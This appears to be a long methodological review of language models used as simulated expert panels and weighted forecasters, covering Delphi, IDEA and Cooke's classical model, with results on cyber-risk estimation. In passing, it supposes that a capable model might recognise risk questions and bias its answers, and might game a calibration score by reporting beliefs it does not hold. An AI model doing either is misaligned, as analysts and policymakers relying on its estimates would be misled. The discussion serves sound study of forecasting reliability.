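They also tried showing the language model only the middle of the statistical forecast and having it correct that value several times. The spread of the new forecast then depends on how much the language model's answers vary. Suppose the original samples run from 80 to 120 and the text implies that demand will double. Correcting each sample gives a range of 160 to 240. Correcting the middle value 25 times could give 200 every time, which would leave a forecast with no uncertainty. Claude did better on the Chronos forecasts when it corrected each sample (0.110 against 0.213), but GPT-5.2 did better when it corrected the middle (0.167 against 0.235).

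## Simulated expert panels that revise after feedback

Fitting a risk model requires past outcomes, which don't exist for some risks, such as attacks made with future AI systems. Analysts often ask a panel of experts for probabilities instead, show them a summary of the panel's answers, and ask again. Researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. The summary acts as an upstream forecast, which each simulated expert reads before revising its own estimate.

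### How Delphi and IDEA work

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists its defining features as anonymous input, repeated rounds, structured feedback and statistical aggregation. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates. The process repeats until the answers settle or the panel completes a set number of rounds, and the analyst then combines the final answers, for example by averaging them. Anonymity makes it harder for one forceful or senior person to sway the rest.

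According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round study with such a panel typically takes three to four months, and in some studies more than 90% of the participants dropped out.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Experts estimate alone, discuss one another's answers, and estimate alone again. The analyst then combines the second estimates. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they do not have to agree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. If an expert is 80% confident in each of many ranges, about 80% of them should contain the truth.

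A pilot with human experts shows what discussion can do. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts knew the hardest exercise the model could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and that the probability without AI was 25%. They worked in two separate groups. These are their answers for an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours:

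| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% | 33.0% |

Discussion brought the experts in each group closer together, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points. Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B argued that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated problems, unlike real malware development. The groups cannot both be close to the true probability, and the agreement within each group does not show which is closer.

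### A calibration test before any feedback

Scalable Delphi gives every role to language models. Five panelists run on the same model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another language model acts as the mediator and summarises their estimates and arguments. The panelists then revise their estimates, and the system averages the final ones.

Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate risks that have no observable outcomes, so they tested the panels on a related quantity that can be measured, the share of tasks that AI agents solve on three cybersecurity benchmarks (BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym). They hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the other rates and from descriptions of the agents.

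The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and a mean error of 4.5 to 6.1 points. For the ECE, an estimated success rate of 30% counts as a 30% forecast for every task the agent attempted. The ECE can be smaller than the mean error because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out.

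Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a perfectly calibrated panel to see how large an ECE chance alone would produce. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each rate rests on 40 tasks, the 95% interval reached 3.7 to 4.8 points. Every model's ECE fell inside it, so these results are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with errors of a few points. On CyberGym, where each rate rests on 1,507 tasks, the interval reached only 0.6 points. All five models in the full test had an ECE between 2.1 and 4.5 points there, which indicates a small but real miscalibration.

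The panels' estimates were also informative. Over all three benchmarks, the two leading models had Brier scores of 0.129 and 0.128, against 0.163 for always forecasting the base rate. Relative to that baseline, resolution lowered the score by 0.040 and calibration error raised it by 0.006. Because the calibration error is squared, 0.006 corresponds to a typical gap of almost 8 percentage points, which is probably a better guide to the error on a single agent than the ECE.

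The stated ranges did much worse than the estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz's framework requires such ranges to contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence level implies. The worst ranges, which missed 61% of the time, clearly fall short of this, although the paper concludes that the method passes its tests. The framework's other requirement for calibration, a positive correlation between estimates and true values, is too weak, because a badly calibrated panel can also meet it.

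This test used a single round, so no panelist saw a summary or revised an answer, and the ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 points measures calibration before revision. Lorenz and Fritz ran the two-round version only on questions from earlier studies of human experts, where they could compare the panelists' answers with the experts' but not with outcomes.

The benchmark questions were also easier than the real ones in one respect, because the panel could see the results of similar agents. An analyst estimating the success of a future cyberattack has no such results to consult. On BountyBench, estimates correlated at about 0.82 with the true rates even when the names of the agents and tasks were hidden, so the panel could infer much of the answer from the table of numbers alone.

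### What changes between rounds

In the two-round runs, feedback removed most of the disagreement between personas on the same model but hardly any of the disagreement between models. On ten quantities from a ransomware scenario, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. One panel's final spread is therefore too narrow to serve as its margin of error, because changing the model would move the answer by almost nine times as much.

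In one case, feedback made a panel's estimate worse. The briefing gave a ransom of $550,000 for victims who pay and a 30% chance of payment. Panelists were meant to start from the first figure, but the wording was ambiguous, and four of the five Opus panelists started from the product of the two, about $165,000. The fifth estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That panelist then cut its estimate to $275,000, writing that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". If the other four kept their estimates, the panel's mean fell to about $194,000, further from the human experts' median of $550,000.

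The GPT-5.1 panel split in the same way, but the one panelist who disagreed kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every panelist on both models gave an initial estimate within 6% of $550,000.

Moving towards the group can also correct a mistake. In the human pilot, one expert in Group B gave 75% for the easiest exercise, while the other two gave 25% and 25.5%. After the discussion, that expert answered 30%. Murray and colleagues found that two participants had misread the question, and this was probably one of them. Panelists can't tell from the numbers alone whether an expert who disagrees with the group misread the question or was the only one to read it correctly, so they have to judge from the reasons.

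Lorenz and Fritz tested another kind of revision on forecasts of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. They gave a GPT-5.1 panel a few years of recent observations, which were within 0.2 millimetres of the earlier trend for each ice sheet. The panel's median forecast for 2300 under strong warming fell by a fifth, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. That is a large change given how closely the observations matched the trend, but Lorenz and Fritz don't say how large the revision should have been, and the forecast can't be checked against the outcome any time soon.

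### Feedback scored against real events

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reports the test that Scalable Delphi lacks, using 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Groups of three models forecast each question, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. The models in a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

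The table gives the log loss (a form of the logarithmic score) of each group's median forecast. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Before feedback | After feedback | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
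| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Feedback helped the mixed groups slightly but not the copies. The only significant result would miss the usual 5% threshold after a correction for four tests, so even the benefit for mixed groups is uncertain.

Log loss combines calibration with resolution. To assess calibration alone, Schneider and Schramm plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies and found no consistent difference before and after feedback. They don't report expected calibration error (ECE). With 202 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated group would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 by chance, so a moderate change could easily be missed in the plots. The largest departure from perfect calibration occurred after feedback, in forecasts near 80% by copies that had the same information.

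The groups may also have become more confident after feedback. In all four settings, log loss varied more from question to question after feedback than before. That would happen if the groups moved their forecasts towards 0% and 100%, which would lower the loss on most questions but raise it on the ones they got wrong. Other changes could produce the same pattern, and the study does not report how extreme the forecasts were.

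The copies' failure to improve fits the fact that personas on one model share its training data and most of its mistakes. A second persona that agrees with the first therefore adds little evidence. Suppose each of five panelists is typically off by 10 points. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 4.5 points. If 80% of the squared error were common to all five, the average would be off by about 9. Feedback can make this worse when a panelist treats similar reasoning from the other four as independent confirmation.

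Detailed personas do not seem to make simulated experts much more independent of one another. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced five different security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's average changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The two human groups in the pilot differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

### Human and simulated panels side by side

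*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison with human experts. Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to assess a scenario in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions.

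The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the factors. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage are each half the human panel's, its total risk is an eighth of theirs, even if the two panels agree on every probability. In some cases, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

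A correction for this tendency would not carry over to other models. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their own simulated panels. For the most capable AI in the scenario, the median human estimate was 30 attackers, up from 10 without AI. The estimate from GPT-5.1's panel was 27, and the estimate from Opus 4.1's was 175. Doubling every estimate might help with a model that estimates too low, but it would move Opus 4.1's much further from the human median.

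The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human panel's distribution of total risk grew longer tails, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen, but the simulated panel's distribution did not.

Narrow ranges can distort the central estimate as well. For quantities, the risk model calculates the mean as

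(lower bound + 4 × best guess + upper bound) / 6

With a best guess of 10 and bounds of 5 and 100, the mean is about 24, but narrowing the bounds to 8 and 12 lowers it to 10. In two other scenarios, which only simulated experts assessed, current AI appeared to lower the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts replacing wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

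The human experts in this study gave two rounds of estimates, but the language models simulating the panel gave only one and did not revise their estimates, because a second round had not improved the results in early trials. Those trials could not have shown whether a second round improved calibration, because there were no outcomes to score the estimates against.

### Why agreement with experts is not calibration

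A simulated panel that matches human experts also reproduces their errors, and the experts in these studies have no track record on such questions. A close match can therefore be weak evidence of accuracy. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 points from Group A's. The two groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. If Group B was right, GPT-5.1 was badly wrong despite agreeing closely with a panel of experts. An earlier simulated panel had also closely matched one of the two groups, apparently the more cautious Group B, so two simulated panels can each match human experts and still contradict each other.

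Agreement among the human experts is no better as a standard. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people aware of their uncertainty might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. The researchers caution that this does not measure calibration, since all the experts might be far from the truth. Scoring experts on questions with known answers would be more informative.

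### The case for tests without outcomes

Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can show their risk estimates to be correct, so they propose looking for failures instead. Any reliable estimator should do well on similar questions with known answers, and should respond sensibly when evidence is added or removed. An estimator that fails either test is unfit for use, whatever the true risk is. Agreement with human experts and sound reasoning count as supporting evidence.

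These tests can expose faults. On Cybench, the correlation between estimates and true rates was near zero or below when the panel saw only anonymous numbers, and rose above 0.85 when it saw full descriptions. It would not have risen if the panel had ignored its evidence. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which is incoherent because that AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the ranking of tasks by difficulty may be partly to blame.

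But passing does not show that estimates of the risk itself are calibrated. If an estimator put every effect of AI at twice its true size, its estimates would still move in the right direction with new evidence and rank the scenarios correctly. Only the benchmark questions could reveal the error, and a model might estimate benchmark scores well but misjudge criminals.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists, who were interested in simulated experts but divided about them. Simulated experts are attractive because human experts who know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. Some participants worried about the lack of empirical evidence. Jackson and colleagues call calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved problem. They also warn of circularity, because the systems estimating the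 danger of AI are built in the same way as the systems they assess. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if it forecasts equally well.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when the whole model can't be checked. In a controlled trial, for example, novices could attempt a hacking task with and without an AI model, and researchers could compare the difference with the panel's estimate for that step. Such trials are expensive, but testing whether feedback preserves calibration could cost less. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $350 running the two leading models through their one-round benchmark tests. Adding a mediator's summary and a second estimate to those tests would let researchers compare ECE before and after revision on the same questions.

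## Seed questions as a test of whom to trust

Nobody can yet check a simulated panel's estimate of the damage from future cyberattacks. But an analyst can decide how far to trust the panel by asking it seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the panel does not. The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out in full in 1991. It weights each expert by their measured record on the seed questions and, unlike a Delphi panel, does not ask experts to revise their answers.

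### How the classical model scores an expert

For each question, experts give three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 40, 100 and 300 for next year's salmonella cases in a province thinks there is a 5% chance of fewer than 40 cases, an even chance of fewer than 100, and a 5% chance of more than 300. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the bins contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

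Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. With N seed questions, let s be the share of true values that fell in a bin and p the share that should have. The test statistic adds up a term for each of the four bins:

T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

T is zero when the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance:

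C = Pr(chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ T)

This is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test. In effect, the method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis (Cooke and Goossens, 1999, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*).

An expert can be calibrated by giving very wide intervals, so the method also has an information score:

I = average over seeds of the sum of p × ln(p/r)

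Here r is the share of the plausible range that a bin covers. That range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the truth, extended by 10% at each end. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this average the best combined score on the seed questions.

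### Why the number of seeds matters

Suppose an expert answers 20 seeds and the true values fall 3, 7, 7 and 3 across the four bins. The shares are 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, so

T = 40 × [0.3 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.7 × ln(0.35/0.45)] = 6.1

and C is about 0.10. The table compares this expert with four others.

| True values in each bin | Seeds | 90% intervals that missed | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
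| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 20 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 20 | 30% | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 6, 14, 14, 6 | 40 | 30% | 12.3 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 50% | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 300, 2,200, 2,200, 300 | 5,000 | 12% | 21.0 | 0.0001 |

The expert with 20 seeds would pass a test at the usual 5% level, even though the 90% intervals missed 30% of the time instead of 10%. With the same shares on 40 seeds, the expert would clearly fail. C measures the strength of the evidence against calibration, not the size of the error, so an expert whose intervals miss half the time on 20 seeds scores about the same as one whose intervals miss 12% of the time on 5,000.

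Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of seeds. Software for the method can calculate T as if there had been fewer seeds, an adjustment called calibration power. Human experts typically answer 10 to 30 seeds, but a language model could answer thousands, and then almost any model would score close to zero.

The calibration score also affects the weights far more than the information score does. If the expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 has an information score of 0.55 and the one with 5, 5, 5 and 5 has 1.21, the second expert gets only 0.3% of the total weight despite giving narrower intervals. Low calibration scores are common. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in past studies scored below 0.05.

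Most upstream forecasts in this field are probabilities of yes-or-no events, which have no quantiles. Cooke proposed a version of the method for such events, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions.

### Weighting language models by their answers to seeds

Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They used subjects from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten choices. In each subject, they used 20% of the questions as seeds and the rest for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. The models wrote out a probability for every choice.

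One panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Another added DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.5 35B, which were mostly weaker.

Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it keeps little of Cooke's scoring. It has no bins, p-value, information score or cut-off. For each model and subject, they calculate

S = average over seeds of ln(probability given to the correct answer)

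and make the model's weight proportional to exp(S), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to correct answers. A model that typically gives the correct answer 0.6 gets twice the weight of one that gives it 0.3. Under Cooke's rule, two experts' weights can differ by a factor of several hundred, as in the example above.

S is a logarithmic score, so it is proper, but it rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Qwen 3.5 Plus had the lowest ECE of the seven models on MMLU-Pro, 0.050, while Claude's was 0.144. Weighting by overall logarithmic score would still give Qwen only about 60% of Claude's weight, because Qwen answered fewer questions correctly.

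The table shows the results for the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro. The Brier scores sum the squared errors over all the answer choices, so they are not comparable with Brier scores for yes-or-no events.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Wrong with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 88.0% | 0.231 | 0.144 | 3.3% |
| Weights from S, by subject | 87.8% | 0.232 | 0.173 | 1.8% |
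| Weights from S, same for all subjects | 87.0% | 0.246 | 0.178 | 1.8% |
| Weights from accuracy, by subject | 85.3% | 0.264 | 0.170 | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.259 | 0.074 | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 0.277 | 0.163 | 1.8% |

Unlike equal weights, seed weights made the panel about as accurate as its best member, but they did not improve calibration. The weighted average had a higher ECE than Claude alone and more than twice the ECE of a majority vote, which uses the share of models that chose an answer as its probability. Zheng and Zhang conclude that their method has the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, but the ECEs in their appendix do not support the claim about calibration.

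On the easier MMLU, the weighted average was right 94.3% of the time and Gemini alone 93.6%. But Gemini was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.026 against the average's 0.155, and had a better Brier score, 0.122 against 0.139. Most of the average's calibration error must have been underconfidence, because even complete certainty about every answer would have overstated its accuracy by less than 6 points. Averaging probabilities often causes underconfidence, and the researchers could have used the same seed questions to recalibrate the average.

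### Panels with corrupted experts

Zheng and Zhang also added simulated bad experts to the panels. Some gave random probabilities, some were confidently wrong, and some always chose the same option. As the share of bad experts grew, majority voting and equal weights lost accuracy quickly, while weights based on seed questions lost much less. Separate weights for each subject were only modestly better than a single weight per model, because these experts were bad in every subject.

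A harder test combined the three leading models with five simulated experts that were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong in economics. Accuracy in economics was 67.4% with equal weights, 71.6% with majority voting, 84.7% with a single weight per model and 88.9% with weights by subject. Scoring the subjects separately revealed the experts' failure in economics, which their good records in biology had hidden.

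Across all subjects, the panel weighted by subject was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the three real models without simulated experts. The simulated experts must therefore have supplied many correct answers that the real models lacked. The result shows that seeds can locate a planted fault, but it is weak evidence of how much a real panel would gain. Zheng and Zhang give no ECE for these runs.

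Separate weights for each subject also need more seed questions. With five seeds per subject, the seven-model panel was right 85.9% of the time on MMLU-Pro using separate weights, compared with 86.5% using a single weight per model. With fifty seeds per subject, separate weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%.

### Objections to the scoring

Critics of the classical model point out that its calibration score is not proper, so experts may gain by stating something they do not believe. For example, suppose 20 seeds are all percentages and an expert knows only that the answers lie between 2% and 98%. For nine seeds the expert answers 0.05, 0.1 and 99.95, and for nine more 0.05, 99.9 and 99.95. For the last two, the expert puts one interval below 2% and the other above 98%. The four bins then contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, which gives a perfect calibration score of 1. The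 information score is also very high, above 3, because almost half of the probability is packed into a tiny interval.

Cooke and Goossens reply that C × I with a cut-off is proper in the long run under suitable assumptions. Those assumptions must rule out the strategy above, because it works with any number of seeds. A human expert would probably be too embarrassed to try it, but a language model trained to maximise the score might discover it.

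Honest experts can also score lower for giving more accurate medians. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same intervals for ten seed questions. One expert's medians exactly match the true values for four of the questions, which moves two of the true values into a different bin. That expert scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores that are well above 0.05.

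The scores also depend on which seeds the analyst chooses. According to Cooke and Goossens, removing one seed out of 20 can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two, though the effect on the final forecast is usually small. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In the paper's own comparison, for a trial of a diagnostic test, the classical model did better than individual experts but worse than a structured group discussion.

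Evidence that weighting improves calibration comes largely from the same seed questions used to set the weights. In 63 past studies, Hanea and Nane found that the weighted forecast was clearly better calibrated than an equally weighted average in 51% of cases and worse in 8%. But the analysts had chosen the weights and the cut-off to do well on those seed questions.

### Seeds that share a cause

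The calculation of C assumes that seeds are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines what happens when they are not. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose unexpectedly around the world that year, even a calibrated expert would have estimated too low on many of the eight, and the classical score would count this one surprise as several separate mistakes.

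In Calleo's simulations, the classical score was below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have been that low for only 5%. The 68% figure came from using 100 strongly related seed questions, which carried only as much information as 13 independent ones.

Calleo's correction divides the number of seeds by a "design effect", which measures how much the dependence increases chance variation in the bins:

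effective number of seeds = N / design effect

If every pair of seeds has the same correlation ρ, the formula for the design effect is

1 + (N − 1) × (0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …)

The correlation here is between the positions of the true values within the expert's distributions. With 20 seed questions and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is about 2.6, so the 20 are equivalent to about eight independent questions. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of seed questions would be equivalent to no more than about 15 independent ones.

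The simplest corrected score uses the effective number of seeds in place of N when calculating T. In the earlier example with 40 seeds, a design effect of 2 would lower T from 12.3 to 6.1 and raise the score from 0.006 to 0.10. This is the same adjustment as calibration power, which analysts had set by judgement. Calleo gives a more accurate version that simulates calibrated experts answering related seeds.

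Calleo estimates the correlation by recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity, and measuring whether seeds that share these features fall at similar points in an expert's distributions. Three past studies used 21, 18 and 20 seeds, which were worth about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. The correction raised the score of one expert on oil and economic growth from 0.011, a clear failure, to 0.107. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and only one came close to 0.05 after the correction.

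These results depend on how the analyst models the correlation between seeds. Under other reasonable choices, the 21 seeds carried as much information as 8 to 15 independent ones. When an expert is too low on most seeds, the analyst also cannot use one set of outcomes to fully separate bias in the expert from a surprise that affected many seeds at once.

The correction makes scores easier to interpret, but it did not improve the combined forecasts. In a simulation with strong dependence and no cut-off, the classical weights gave an error of 0.834 relative to equal weights, and the corrected weights gave 0.858. The classical score exaggerated the evidence against every expert, but it still reduced the weights of the miscalibrated experts most.

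### Testing a revision on seeds

Zheng and Zhang's models did not see one another's answers, so their study does not test revision. But an analyst could use the same approach by treating the upstream forecast and the language model's revision as two competing experts. For each seed question, the analyst would give the model the upstream forecast just as in real use, record the revision, and score both against the outcome. No published study appears to have used seed questions in this way.

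A pass mark on Cooke's score would be a poor way to decide whom to trust. Suppose that on 20 seed questions, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1 for the upstream forecast and 3, 7, 7 and 3 for the revision. The revision would pass at the 5% level even though its intervals missed three times as often as the upstream forecast's. Cooke's weights do better, because they would give the revision only about 14% of the weight even if its information score were 1.5 times the upstream forecast's.

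Zheng and Zhang's formula would give the upstream forecast and the revision nearly equal weight. If the upstream forecast had an average logarithmic score of −0.50 and the revision a worse one of −0.55, the revision would still get 49% of the weight. The formula limits the influence of very bad experts, but a revision usually stays close to the forecast it started from.

For yes-or-no events, the analyst can compare Brier scores seed by seed. With P for the upstream forecast, Q for the revision and Y for the outcome,

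gain = average over seeds of (P − Y)² − (Q − Y)²

The upstream forecast stays in use unless the average gain from revising it is reliably above zero. Suppose that gain is 0.010 and the differences for individual seeds have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 400 seeds, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is −0.002, so the revision fails. With 1,400 seeds it is +0.003, so the revision passes. But if those 1,400 seeds were so closely related that they held only as much information as 350 independent ones, the lower end would be −0.003 and the revision would fail. This is a real risk with prediction markets, where one election can settle dozens of contracts.

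A positive gain does not guarantee calibration, as the earlier example of the overstated split shows. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities should also compare the calibration error of P and Q on the same seeds, and recalibrate Q if its error is larger. A revision that fails the seed test might still be worth including at a small weight in a mix with the upstream forecast.

The analyst can also accept revisions only for some kinds of question, such as those with prices near 50%, where models have done best against markets. Each kind then needs enough seeds of its own. Testing many kinds also makes false successes more likely. If a model's revisions are worthless for all ten kinds of question tested, separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of accepting at least one kind. Testing the accepted kinds again on a second set of seeds, kept aside until then, would expose most such errors.

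### Seeds unlike the real questions, and answers the model remembers

A good record on seeds is useful only if it carries over to the questions that matter. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment with teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers were better calibrated and more informative on technical questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge, so general-knowledge seeds would not have identified the technical experts. In a Dutch study of weather forecasters, forecasts up to 12 hours ahead were much better calibrated than longer-range ones, so a good record on seeds that resolve quickly may be weak evidence of calibration on long-range forecasts.

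Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in the same format as the real questions, since skill at one kind of estimate may not transfer to another. For a revision task, this means including the upstream forecast in the prompt, because a model's record when forecasting alone does not show how well it will adjust another system's probability.

The upstream forecasts must also have similar errors on the seed questions and the target questions. A model that moves every price towards 50% would pass a test on seed questions from a market with overconfident prices, but it would worsen Kalshi's political prices, which are already too close to 50%.

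A seed question works only if the expert does not know the answer, and Hanea and Nane warn against seeds that test recall. MMLU has been public since about 2021, so the models in Zheng and Zhang's study may have seen many of its questions and answers in training. The weight given to each model could therefore partly reflect what it had memorised.

If a model has memorized the outcomes of some seed questions, its revisions would look better than they are. Suppose a calibrated source gives a probability of 0.80 to each of 1,000 past events, and a model has memorized the outcomes of a representative 100 of them. It answers 0 or 1 for those and copies the source for the rest. Its Brier score is 0.144, against 0.160 for the source. The model would pass the test easily with a gain of 0.016, but it would not improve forecasts of future events.

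The safest seed questions are ones that nobody can answer yet. Hanea and Nane rank predictions in the same field as the most desirable, if their answers become known soon after the experts respond. An analyst could record a model's revisions of current market prices or risk scores, wait for the outcomes, and then decide whether to use the revisions. This takes time, and a new version of the model would need a new test.
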